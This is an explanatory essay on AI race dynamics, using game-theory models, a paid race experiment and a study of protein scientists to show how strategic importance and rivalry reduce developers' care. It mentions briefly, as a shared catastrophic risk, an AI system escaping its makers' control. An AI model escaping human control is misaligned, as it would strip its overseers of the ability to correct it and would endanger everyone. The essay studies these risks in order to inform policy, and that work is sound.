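# How Strategic Importance Changes the Incentives of AI Laboratories, Companies, Governments and Universities

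## Strategic importance and the cost of staying out

Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that enables machines to write, program, translate, recognise images and do other tasks that once needed a person. A few frontier laboratories develop the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the leading laboratories are American, and their closest competitors are Chinese. The laboratories depend on companies that pay for chips and data centres, on governments that fund, buy and regulate AI, and on universities that train the researchers.

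People in AI laboratories, companies, governments and universities have asked whether the most powerful AI systems should be built at all, or built more slowly. Once they believe that AI will determine which countries and firms are strong, they also have to ask what happens if others build it and they do not. The White House expressed this belief in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which described a race for "global dominance" and predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

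The argument runs in four steps:

1. AI affects relative position. A state or firm cares how its AI compares with its rivals' AI, as well as how well it works.
2. The cost of abstaining therefore depends on what rivals do. This cost is what an actor expects to lose by not building or using the technology, given the conduct of others. It is low if everyone holds back and high if the others go ahead.
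3. No actor can bind the others. A laboratory that stops has no power to stop its competitors, and states have no court or police force above them.
4. Each actor therefore compares building with being left behind, where it would otherwise have compared building with not building.

W. G. Nicholson reasoned in much the same way in a British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis (1978) quotes in a footnote to *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He was considering whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. Nicholson still preferred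 that to being much worse off, so he favoured building the railway. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the case in which neither side built.

A little algebra makes the argument exact. Let V be what the technology is worth to an actor whatever its rivals do, and C its full cost, including the danger of accidents. If position did not matter, the actor would build when V > C. Now let p be the probability that a rival builds, L the loss from lacking the technology when the rival has it, and F the first-mover advantage, meaning the extra benefit of developing it before a rival does. The actor builds when

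V + pL + (1 − p)F > C.

Suppose V is 4, C is 10, L is 20 and F is zero. The technology is not worth building for its own sake, but the actor will build it if it thinks the chance that a rival builds, p, is above 30 percent. Reassurance about the rival can lower p and remove the reason to build. Reassurance stops working if F is also large, because the actor then gains by building whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

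The inequality probably overstates the case for restraint, because it holds C fixed. Some dangers, such as an AI system escaping its makers' control, fall on everyone. A laboratory that expects a rival to run that risk anyway will think its own caution adds little safety.

Some officials put L very high. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter", as ChinaTechNews reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who found lagging behind a rival unacceptable might tolerate a ten percent or greater chance of losing control of AI.

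### What makes a technology strategic

Strategic importance is the degree to which people believe that a technology decides a state's military, economic or industrial position relative to others. A technology can be very useful without having much of it. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula for telling the difference:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

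Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the firm or military service making the decision, so firms and services left to themselves will not handle the asset as the nation needs. Nationalization here means the degree to which that cost or benefit falls on one nation and not also on its rivals, rather than state ownership.

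Because the factors are multiplied, a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so Ding and Dafoe do not count them as strategic. The international fusion project ITER would be extremely hard for a competitor to copy, but it scores low because any advances it makes will spread across countries.

Oil scores high throughout, for three reasons. First, a few large producers dominate a market that newcomers struggle to enter, which Ding and Dafoe call the cumulative logic. Second, oil improves the whole economy and the whole military, but no single buyer has enough reason to pay for all of those benefits (the infrastructure logic). Third, an enemy can cut off the supply (the dependency logic). Before the Second World War, Japan relied on the United States for 80 percent of its oil, and the American embargo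 of 1941 had devastating effects on its forces.

These considerations can conflict. Winston Churchill had to decide whether to convert the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would give the navy faster ships with a longer range, but it would have to come from distant countries, whereas Britain had plenty of its own coal. The disadvantage of staying with coal depended partly on which fuel other navies used.

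Ding and Dafoe ask when leaders should treat an asset as strategic, but the pressure to build comes from what leaders actually believe is strategic, and they have been wrong before. In 1986, during an American panic about Japanese technology, the US Commerce Department reported a trade deficit of $2.6 billion in high-tech industries, and a number of councils and commissions followed. The department's category included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

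### Military, economic and industrial importance

People often mean different things when they call AI strategic. Its military importance is its effect on a state's ability to fight, deter and spy. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (the broadcaster's abbreviation for AI), Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes efforts by China's army to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This speed is valuable only relative to the enemy's, so a headquarters that decides in ten minutes has an advantage only if the enemy's takes longer.

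AI's economic importance comes from its effects on national income, profits and the power to set standards. A country can gain much of this benefit without leading in AI, because it can grow richer by using AI bought from abroad.

Industrial importance concerns the capacity to produce goods, on which both armies and incomes depend. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 leans toward this kind of importance. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Policy* article, reports that Beijing sees AI as a way to raise industrial productivity and cope with demographic problems. The plan targets 70 percent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though outside observers seem unsure what the percentage measures. The same article puts the best Chinese models only a few months behind the American ones.

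What an actor loses by staying out depends on the kind of competition it cares about. The side without the best model may lose a contest to find flaws in an enemy's software. In manufacturing, companies fall behind if they are slow to use AI, but a model some months old may be good enough. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman compares better models to faster cars. Going from 300 to 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers, his analogy for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, but hardly anyone else would notice. Furman also doubts that the AI race has a finish line.

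Ding and Dafoe (2020) took a related view. They thought that AI mattered most as infrastructure, like electricity, and that its effective spread would take decades if it followed earlier technologies of that kind. It may spread faster than that, since the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. Even so, the first premise looks weaker for ordinary business than for cyber operations and advanced weapons. Ding and Dafoe expected that military leads would also be hard to keep wherever the software builds directly on open civilian research.

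### Pressure without bad intent

None of the four steps needs anyone to be reckless or malicious. In 2019, most discussion sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses one unethically. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structure, in which the situation itself can push decision-makers, even "well-intentioned and competent ones", towards costly or risky choices.

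"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" distinguishes structural risks from accidents and misuse by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. Stopping a criminal prevents a misuse, and a more careful engineer prevents an accident. When the cause is structural, the risk stays about the same, because the next person in the job faces the same incentives. The paper compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Structural pressure therefore means pressure that comes from an actor's situation and would affect almost anyone in it, whatever their motives.

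Their main example is the death of a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

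Still, somebody switched off that brake. In the LessWrong discussion *why i hate the accident vs misuse ai x risk dichotomy*, the researcher Rohin Shah remarked that calling a problem "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another participant placed negligence between accident and misuse. These are fair complaints about the word, because an engineer can face pressure that would tempt almost anyone and still be at fault for giving in to it.

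The same conditions exist in frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that countries face a similar choice if they think others are not adopting comparable safety measures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when the firms privately understood that outsized harm was probable. The respondent had seen this happen in the car and chemical industries, so the opinion is informed, but it is not a measurement.

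Between states, this pressure reinforces itself. The political scientist John Herz described this security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them gather power because they fear attack, which makes other groups less secure, so they gather power too. Jervis showed that this can happen even if every state is content with the status quo. A government that sincerely wants restraint can't promise it on behalf of its successors. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any country's coast. Similarly, a state can use AI that searches software for weaknesses to close holes in its own networks or to enter a neighbour's. In the inequality above, one side's precaution raises the other side's p, and perhaps its L.

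### What the argument does not claim

Competition need not lower safety. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that developers and states may value safety and still fear falling behind, but add that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. For example, a bank choosing between two models has good reason to avoid the one that leaks its customers' data. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. In this model, evenly matched firms can both pause as long as their systems are not too far ahead of that knowledge, and they race only beyond that point.

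The actors also still have a choice. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, thought that the United States would go down the path of autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and their machine speed put American forces at a disadvantage. Rivals can negotiate over a policy that depends on what the other side does. They have negotiated limits in such situations before, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In November 2026 Bessent, who had said that nothing else would matter, told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement after the talks, so Bessent's account is weak evidence of restraint, though it does show two rivals discussing a limit.

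Motives still matter. Jervis observed that decision-makers who agree about a threat can still differ over how much they will give up for a little more security. An actor that wants to dominate others has a large F from the start, and no promise from a rival will reassure it. Structural pressure explains why cautious actors may end up acting like ambitious ones, but it doesn't imply that all actors are cautious.

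### Four kinds of actor

The same comparison between building and being left behind reaches different organisations as different decisions:

- A frontier laboratory decides whether to train and release its next model now or hold it back for more testing, when a competitor may release first.
- A company that finances or supplies AI decides how much to spend on chips and data centres before it knows whether they will pay. It also decides whether to sell to armed forces, and with what limits on use.
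- A government decides how strictly to regulate an industry that it also funds, buys from and relies on against other states.
- A university decides whether to accept defence money and the restrictions on publication that may come with it, or to keep its research open and risk losing touch with the frontier.

What universities lose by staying out of the AI race is easy to overlook because nobody expects them to win it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Few academic departments can afford that, so researchers without a partner that has the computing power can study the most capable models only with whatever access the developers choose to give them.

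## A model of two countries choosing between speed and caution

In the inequality above, the rival built with a fixed probability p. A real rival makes the same calculation at the same time, so its choice depends on what it expects the first actor to do. Game theory models choices that depend on each other in this way. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out a very simple game of this kind for RAND, an American research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can stand in for human thought on most economic and military tasks.

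Two countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one of them then develops AGI first. Four numbers decide what each can expect:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later. The first-mover advantage is A − B.
- x is the chance that a cautious country still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
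- c is the cost of catastrophic risks such as misuse, war or loss of control. Both countries bear it if either one accelerates.

Caution here means working at an ordinary pace. In the model, AGI arrives whatever the countries do, so they choose only how fast to build it.

Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that is cautious too expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, its chance of coming first rises to 1 − x, but it also brings on the cost c, so it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first amount from the second shows that acceleration pays when

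(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the gain from racing, which is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the advantage of being first. The table gives a country's expected payoff in each situation when B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 20, first for A = 100 and then for A = 180.

| What the country does | Expected payoff | A = 100 | A = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays cautious, as its rival does | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 100 |
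| Accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 56 | 112 |
| Stays cautious while its rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 24 | 48 |
| Accelerates, as its rival does | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 40 | 80 |

When A is 100, the gain from racing is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is less than c. A country that abandons mutual caution lowers its payoff from 60 to 56, so neither has a reason to. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slows down alone lowers its payoff from 40 to 24. This is a coordination game, in which each country prefers to match the other's choice.

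When A is 180, the gain is 0.2 × 160 = 32, which is more than c. Accelerating against a cautious rival now raises a country's payoff from 100 to 112, and slowing down against a fast one lowers it from 80 to 48. Each country therefore accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 80 instead of the 100 they would get if both were cautious. This is again the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950 and Albert Tucker later named after two suspects who are each tempted to betray the other.

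The only change between the two cases is that the prize has grown. Neither country has become more hostile or more careless, and racing is no more dangerous than before.

In the first case, mutual caution is stable but can still break down if either country doubts that the other will be cautious. With these numbers, a country does better by accelerating if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is above 20 percent.

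### Why speed is the best answer to speed

If the rival accelerates, the country faces the shared danger whether or not it accelerates too. The term −c therefore appears in both of the last two rows of the table and drops out of the comparison between them, however large c is. Accelerating is the better choice if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > 0, which is true whenever coming first is worth more than coming second. Slowing down alone would reduce the country's chance of winning without reducing the danger.

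This result assumes that a second racer adds no danger, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that a second racer increases the shared cost. If A is 100 and the second racer adds more than 16 to the cost, each country does best to be cautious whatever the other does. If A is 180 and the second racer adds more than 32, each country does best to race against a cautious rival and hold back against a fast one, which is the game of chicken.

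Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption in another way. They study superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, and make the danger depend on how careful the winner was. In their model, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and wins causes none. Pausing therefore makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely even when the rival races.

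The model's formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be for a state to have reason to pause. In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, where small differences in capability matter a lot, a state should match its rival's pause if it thinks the harm from a catastrophe would exceed about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. It should pause even if its rival races when it thinks the harm would exceed about 8.9 times that value. A government that takes human extinction seriously could easily pass the second threshold, but one that imagines a bad industrial accident probably would not.

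However, "pause" is a loose term, because the paused state in this example still wins about 18 percent of the time. That chance of winning makes pausing worthwhile. If a paused state could never win, the harm from catastrophe would cancel out again, as it does in RAND's game.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) concludes that the size of the catastrophe never deters a country from racing. Suppose a system is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first, provided there is no disaster, and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs 2 and has an even chance of causing a disaster that costs each side 40. The country that deploys expects 5 − 20 − 2 = −17. If it lets its rival deploy, it expects −20. So it deploys, even though it expects a loss. If the disaster costs 400, it expects −197 from deploying and −200 from letting its rival deploy, and the difference is still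 3.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, and that its system will be just as dangerous. Tan notes that RAND's game concerns the choice before a race begins, whereas in his game the race is already under way. His result therefore matches the last two rows of the table and does not affect the first two. The size of the catastrophe can still deter a country that thinks its rival might hold back.

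### One winner and shared beliefs

RAND's game ends when one country develops AGI. In practice the other country would probably keep going, and might not be far behind. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, B is closer to A than officials assume. In the second case above, raising B from 20 to above 80 brings the gain from racing below 20, and mutual caution becomes stable again. Abraham and colleagues also mention that coming second could be better than coming first if a country can copy what its rival paid to discover.

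But a second developer can also cause accidents. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that each state spends less on safety when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Without a single winner, the prize is smaller but the technology can be more dangerous, and RAND's inequality can't show which effect is larger.

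The two countries in RAND's game also agree on every number. Suppose instead that one government thinks A is 180 and the other thinks it is 100. The first will accelerate whatever the second does. The second would prefer mutual caution, but if it expects the first to accelerate, its best reply is to accelerate too, so optimism in one government is enough to start a race.

Each country may also think it is the more careful one. Tan calls the effect of this belief a "saviour premium". Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100, and a country thinks its own system would be safe 90 percent of the time and its rival's only 80 percent. By its own estimate, getting there first reduces its expected loss by 10. This incentive to race grows with the size of the possible disaster. Both countries can believe they are the more careful one, although at least one must be wrong.

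### When the countries can react to each other

Governments revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. In each round there is a probability q that AGI does not arrive. The countries then collect an interim return from ordinary progress and play again. Each gets R if both were cautious and P if both accelerated, while a country that accelerated alone gets T. If each country must fix its pace at the start and keep to it, mutual caution is stable when

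((1 − q) / q) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R − T.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the square bracket equals 32 − 20 = 12. If q is 0.9, a country has to earn at least 1.33 more per round from caution than from accelerating alone. If q is 0.5, it has to earn at least 12 more. Either margin would be hard to achieve, since a country that speeds up would normally expect to earn more from its AI in the meantime.

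The prospects improve if countries can respond to each other. In what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, both stay cautious until one accelerates, and after that both accelerate for good. Mutual caution then survives when

c + (q / (1 − q)) × (R − P) > (1 − q)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + q(T − P).

Leaving out the interim returns makes the condition easier to follow. With A at 180, lasting caution is worth 100. A country that cheats expects 112 if AGI arrives in that same round and 80 if it arrives later, when both countries are racing. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance that AGI arrives immediately is above 62.5 percent. The threat of retaliation can therefore keep two countries cautious even if they would certainly race when choosing only once. The threat weakens as AGI seems closer, because there may be no later round in which to retaliate. RAND's model keeps q, the chance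 of AGI, the same in every round, though Abraham and colleagues accept that it might grow as research accumulates.

Retaliation also requires each country to notice that the other has sped up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem using two firms that advance a technology whose growing risks could end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. The firms may never stop if they find out slowly enough, which makes disaster certain. Fudenberg and Koh quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2026 that he would prefer a joint slowdown but that an enforceable one would be very hard to arrange.

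When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in monitoring can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened. This is because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. Further improvement in monitoring restores the early stop.

### What rivals know about each other's strength

Knowing how capable a rival is has different effects from knowing what it is doing. The best-known model of this predates RAND's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and an upper limit, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that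 its AI works as intended. Otherwise, there is a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The surprising result concerns information. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

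- zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own;
- 33 percent if each team knows only its own;
- 42 percent if both teams know both.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it finds it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When everything is public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, however strong they both are. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

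More teams usually make matters worse. With five teams, the first of the three figures above rises from zero to 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information generally increases the danger, but found exceptions. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when each also knows the other's.

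Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the conclusion depends on an assumption about luck. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, so they added a number for how decisive a small lead is. At zero, the better performer has no advantage, and as the number grows without limit, the model approaches the older one. In their main simulation, which has high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

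When luck matters more than this, two closely matched states gain little by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues similarly found that both of their thresholds for pausing fall when capability predicts the winner less reliably. Public information lets a state that is far behind see that it has little to gain by taking risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented much of the rush. By contrast, the Americans learned from the launch of the satellite Sputnik that they were in a close race, which encouraged them to rush.

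These examples were chosen to fit a theory, and some fit better than others. South Africa's secret nuclear programme appears as a case of a small gap between a state and a capable leader, but the country built only six bombs and was far behind the superpowers.

The models reach different conclusions about information partly because they cover different kinds of it. In RAND's repeated game and in *Racing to Ruin*, rivals learn about each other's conduct, and agreements are impossible without that knowledge. In *Racing to the Precipice*, they learn about strength but cannot make agreements, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. In practice, an inspector who checks whether a laboratory has slowed down will probably also learn how advanced it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes another model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden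 capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, which is a reason to accept inspections that reveal capabilities too.

### Leaders and laggards

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a race with public information is most dangerous when it is close. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found that a race is sometimes more dangerous when it is less close. In its model, two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

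A country that is behind can't match the leader safely. If it badly wants to win and the best version of its technology has a fair chance of succeeding, it may deploy that version before it understands the dangers. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands, so the risk falls. But if enmity is moderate, or the trailing country's technology is too weak to win, that country waits. In that case, the race becomes more dangerous as the trailing country catches up.

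The two models differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once and never learn. A team that has fallen behind also has no chance of a lucky win, so it stops competing when the leader is far enough ahead. A single choice with no learning seems a poor description of AI, where developers release new models every few months and learn from each one. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can test whether people who fall behind take more risks.

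Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one of their calculations, enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. Both states hold back from using the most powerful version of the technology if deploying it carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent, but both use it if the risk is below about 17 percent. Researchers who reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. When enmity is higher, states are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, so the same research is more likely to help.

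RAND's game can produce the same effect. With A at 100, the gain from racing is 16. If safety research lowers c from 20 to 15, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and each country's payoff falls from 60 to 45. The harm comes from modest safety improvements, which make racing worthwhile without making it safe. If c fell to zero, both countries would still get 60 even if they raced.

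The models' results are much more consistent on enmity. In *Racing to the Precipice*, *Safety Not Guaranteed* and the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues, more enmity never makes a race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. RAND's game has no separate number for enmity, but a country that dreads its rival's victory has a low B, which increases the gain from racing.

A leader may be able to raise B deliberately. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technical knowledge and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. When the rewards of leadership are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

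## Experiments and field data on competition and care

The formal models show what competitors should do if they weigh their payoffs correctly. Real people may behave differently, and few studies have directly tested how they trade speed against care. The computer scientists Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published one such study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in July 2026.

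### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing each other to develop a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for Safe development. Against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2, compared with 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

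Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe. If every move was Unsafe, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

At 60 percent, these rules create a dilemma much like the one in RAND's game. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27. But a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe gets only 5.4. At 10 percent the dilemma disappears, because two Unsafe players can expect about 61 points each.

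Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's risk appetite, measured by a choice among six gambles, to help predict how that person played. Instead, people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict their moves.

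The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, so people may respond to danger when the difference in risk is large enough. However, the three groups played at different times and had different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of players in the 10 percent group and 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe is no longer statistically significant.

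Fernández Domingos and Han then used 2,888 decisions by 338 people to look at whether events earlier in a race predicted later moves. This analysis was exploratory because they chose it after their main predictions had failed, so its results still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The most robust predictor was the rival's last move. For a player in an average position who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. If the player were otherwise equally likely to make either move, that would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 65 percent.

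The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, on which the paper's title is based. The two fullest models differ only in whether they account for the player's first move. In both, when the two players had last chosen Safe, those who were further ahead played Unsafe less often. But the effect was statistically significant in only one model, and only just (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those with a larger lead were estimated to play Unsafe slightly more often. The effect of relative position is hard to isolate because players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so people who like taking risks tend to end up in the lead.

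Both results are weaker in a model of the kind the researchers preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe than others. In this model, the effects of the rival's last move and of race position fall just short of significance (p = 0.057 and 0.064). The strongest predictor is the player's own last move, and people who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again. The influence of the rival's move is still the better supported finding, since it is strong in every version of the main analysis that includes it.

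Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show whether competition made anyone less careful. They are evidence only about how people behave once they are competing. Other experiments have varied the terms of the contest, and Fernández Domingos and Han report that people in them often took greater risks when the winner received a larger share of the reward or when they themselves had little chance of winning.

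The risk was also private, in that a winner's setback cost the loser nothing. The danger from AI is largely shared, as it is in RAND's game. It isn't obvious whether sharing the danger makes people more or less cautious. It weakens the case for caution in RAND's game, but people who will gamble with their own £2 may be more reluctant to gamble with a stranger's.

### Races between protein scientists

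Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied competition among structural biologists, who have much more at stake. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. They then deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. More time spent on the crystal and the model usually produces a better structure, but the first team to publish gets more of the credit, so each team has to decide when its work is good enough.

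The archive allowed Hill and Stein to measure four things that researchers can rarely observe together:

- Potential is the number of citations that a structure could expect, relative to others. They predicted it from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and how many papers already discussed it.
- Competition means that a second team had already deposited a nearly identical protein when the first team's structure came out.
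- Speed is the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. It leaves out the time spent growing crystals.
- Quality combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data held back for testing, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists can't inflate them.

Hill and Stein's sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. In ordinary university and company laboratories, the high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, compared with a base of about 6 percent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 22 months. The quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly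 the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

The most important proteins therefore received the least careful work. Hill and Stein argue that importance attracts competitors and that fear of competitors makes scientists hurry. If they are right, strategic importance could reduce care in the same way, by attracting more competing developers.

The quality gap might instead exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Larger proteins are more difficult, but adjusting for size reduced the gap by only about 10 percent. Careless scientists might also prefer prestigious projects, but that would not fully explain the gap, because a substantial one remained between projects led by the same scientist.

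A more demanding test uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map a wide variety of proteins. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, while other laboratories publish on more than four-fifths, so they have less reason to care about being first. The quality of their work fell less steeply as potential rose than it did in other laboratories, which would not happen if difficulty explained the whole decline. The difference implies that competition lowered the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate, because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

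Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins are no more complex, but they attract more races, probably because of their medical uses. From this comparison, Hill and Stein estimated that a 3.3-percentage-point rise in the chance of a race shortens the work by about two months and lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

One result fits Hill and Stein's account less well. Teams that were actually in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein argue that care depends on how threatened a team feels, and that an actual race is a poor measure of this because teams often don't know who else is working on their protein. That is plausible, but it means their main estimates depend on a perceived threat they could not observe.

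They therefore varied the threat directly in a survey of 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a project with almost certainly no rival expected to finish it in 17 months, while those who imagined almost certain competition expected to finish in 11 months and planned checks that scored 3.4 percent lower. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found effects in the same direction in almost every field. However, fewer than one in ten of those contacted for the wider survey completed it, and the projects were imaginary. Scientists may also be more willing to admit working faster than skipping checks.

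Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear, and poor quality can hold up other research in the meantime. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were less sharp than recommended for designing drugs.

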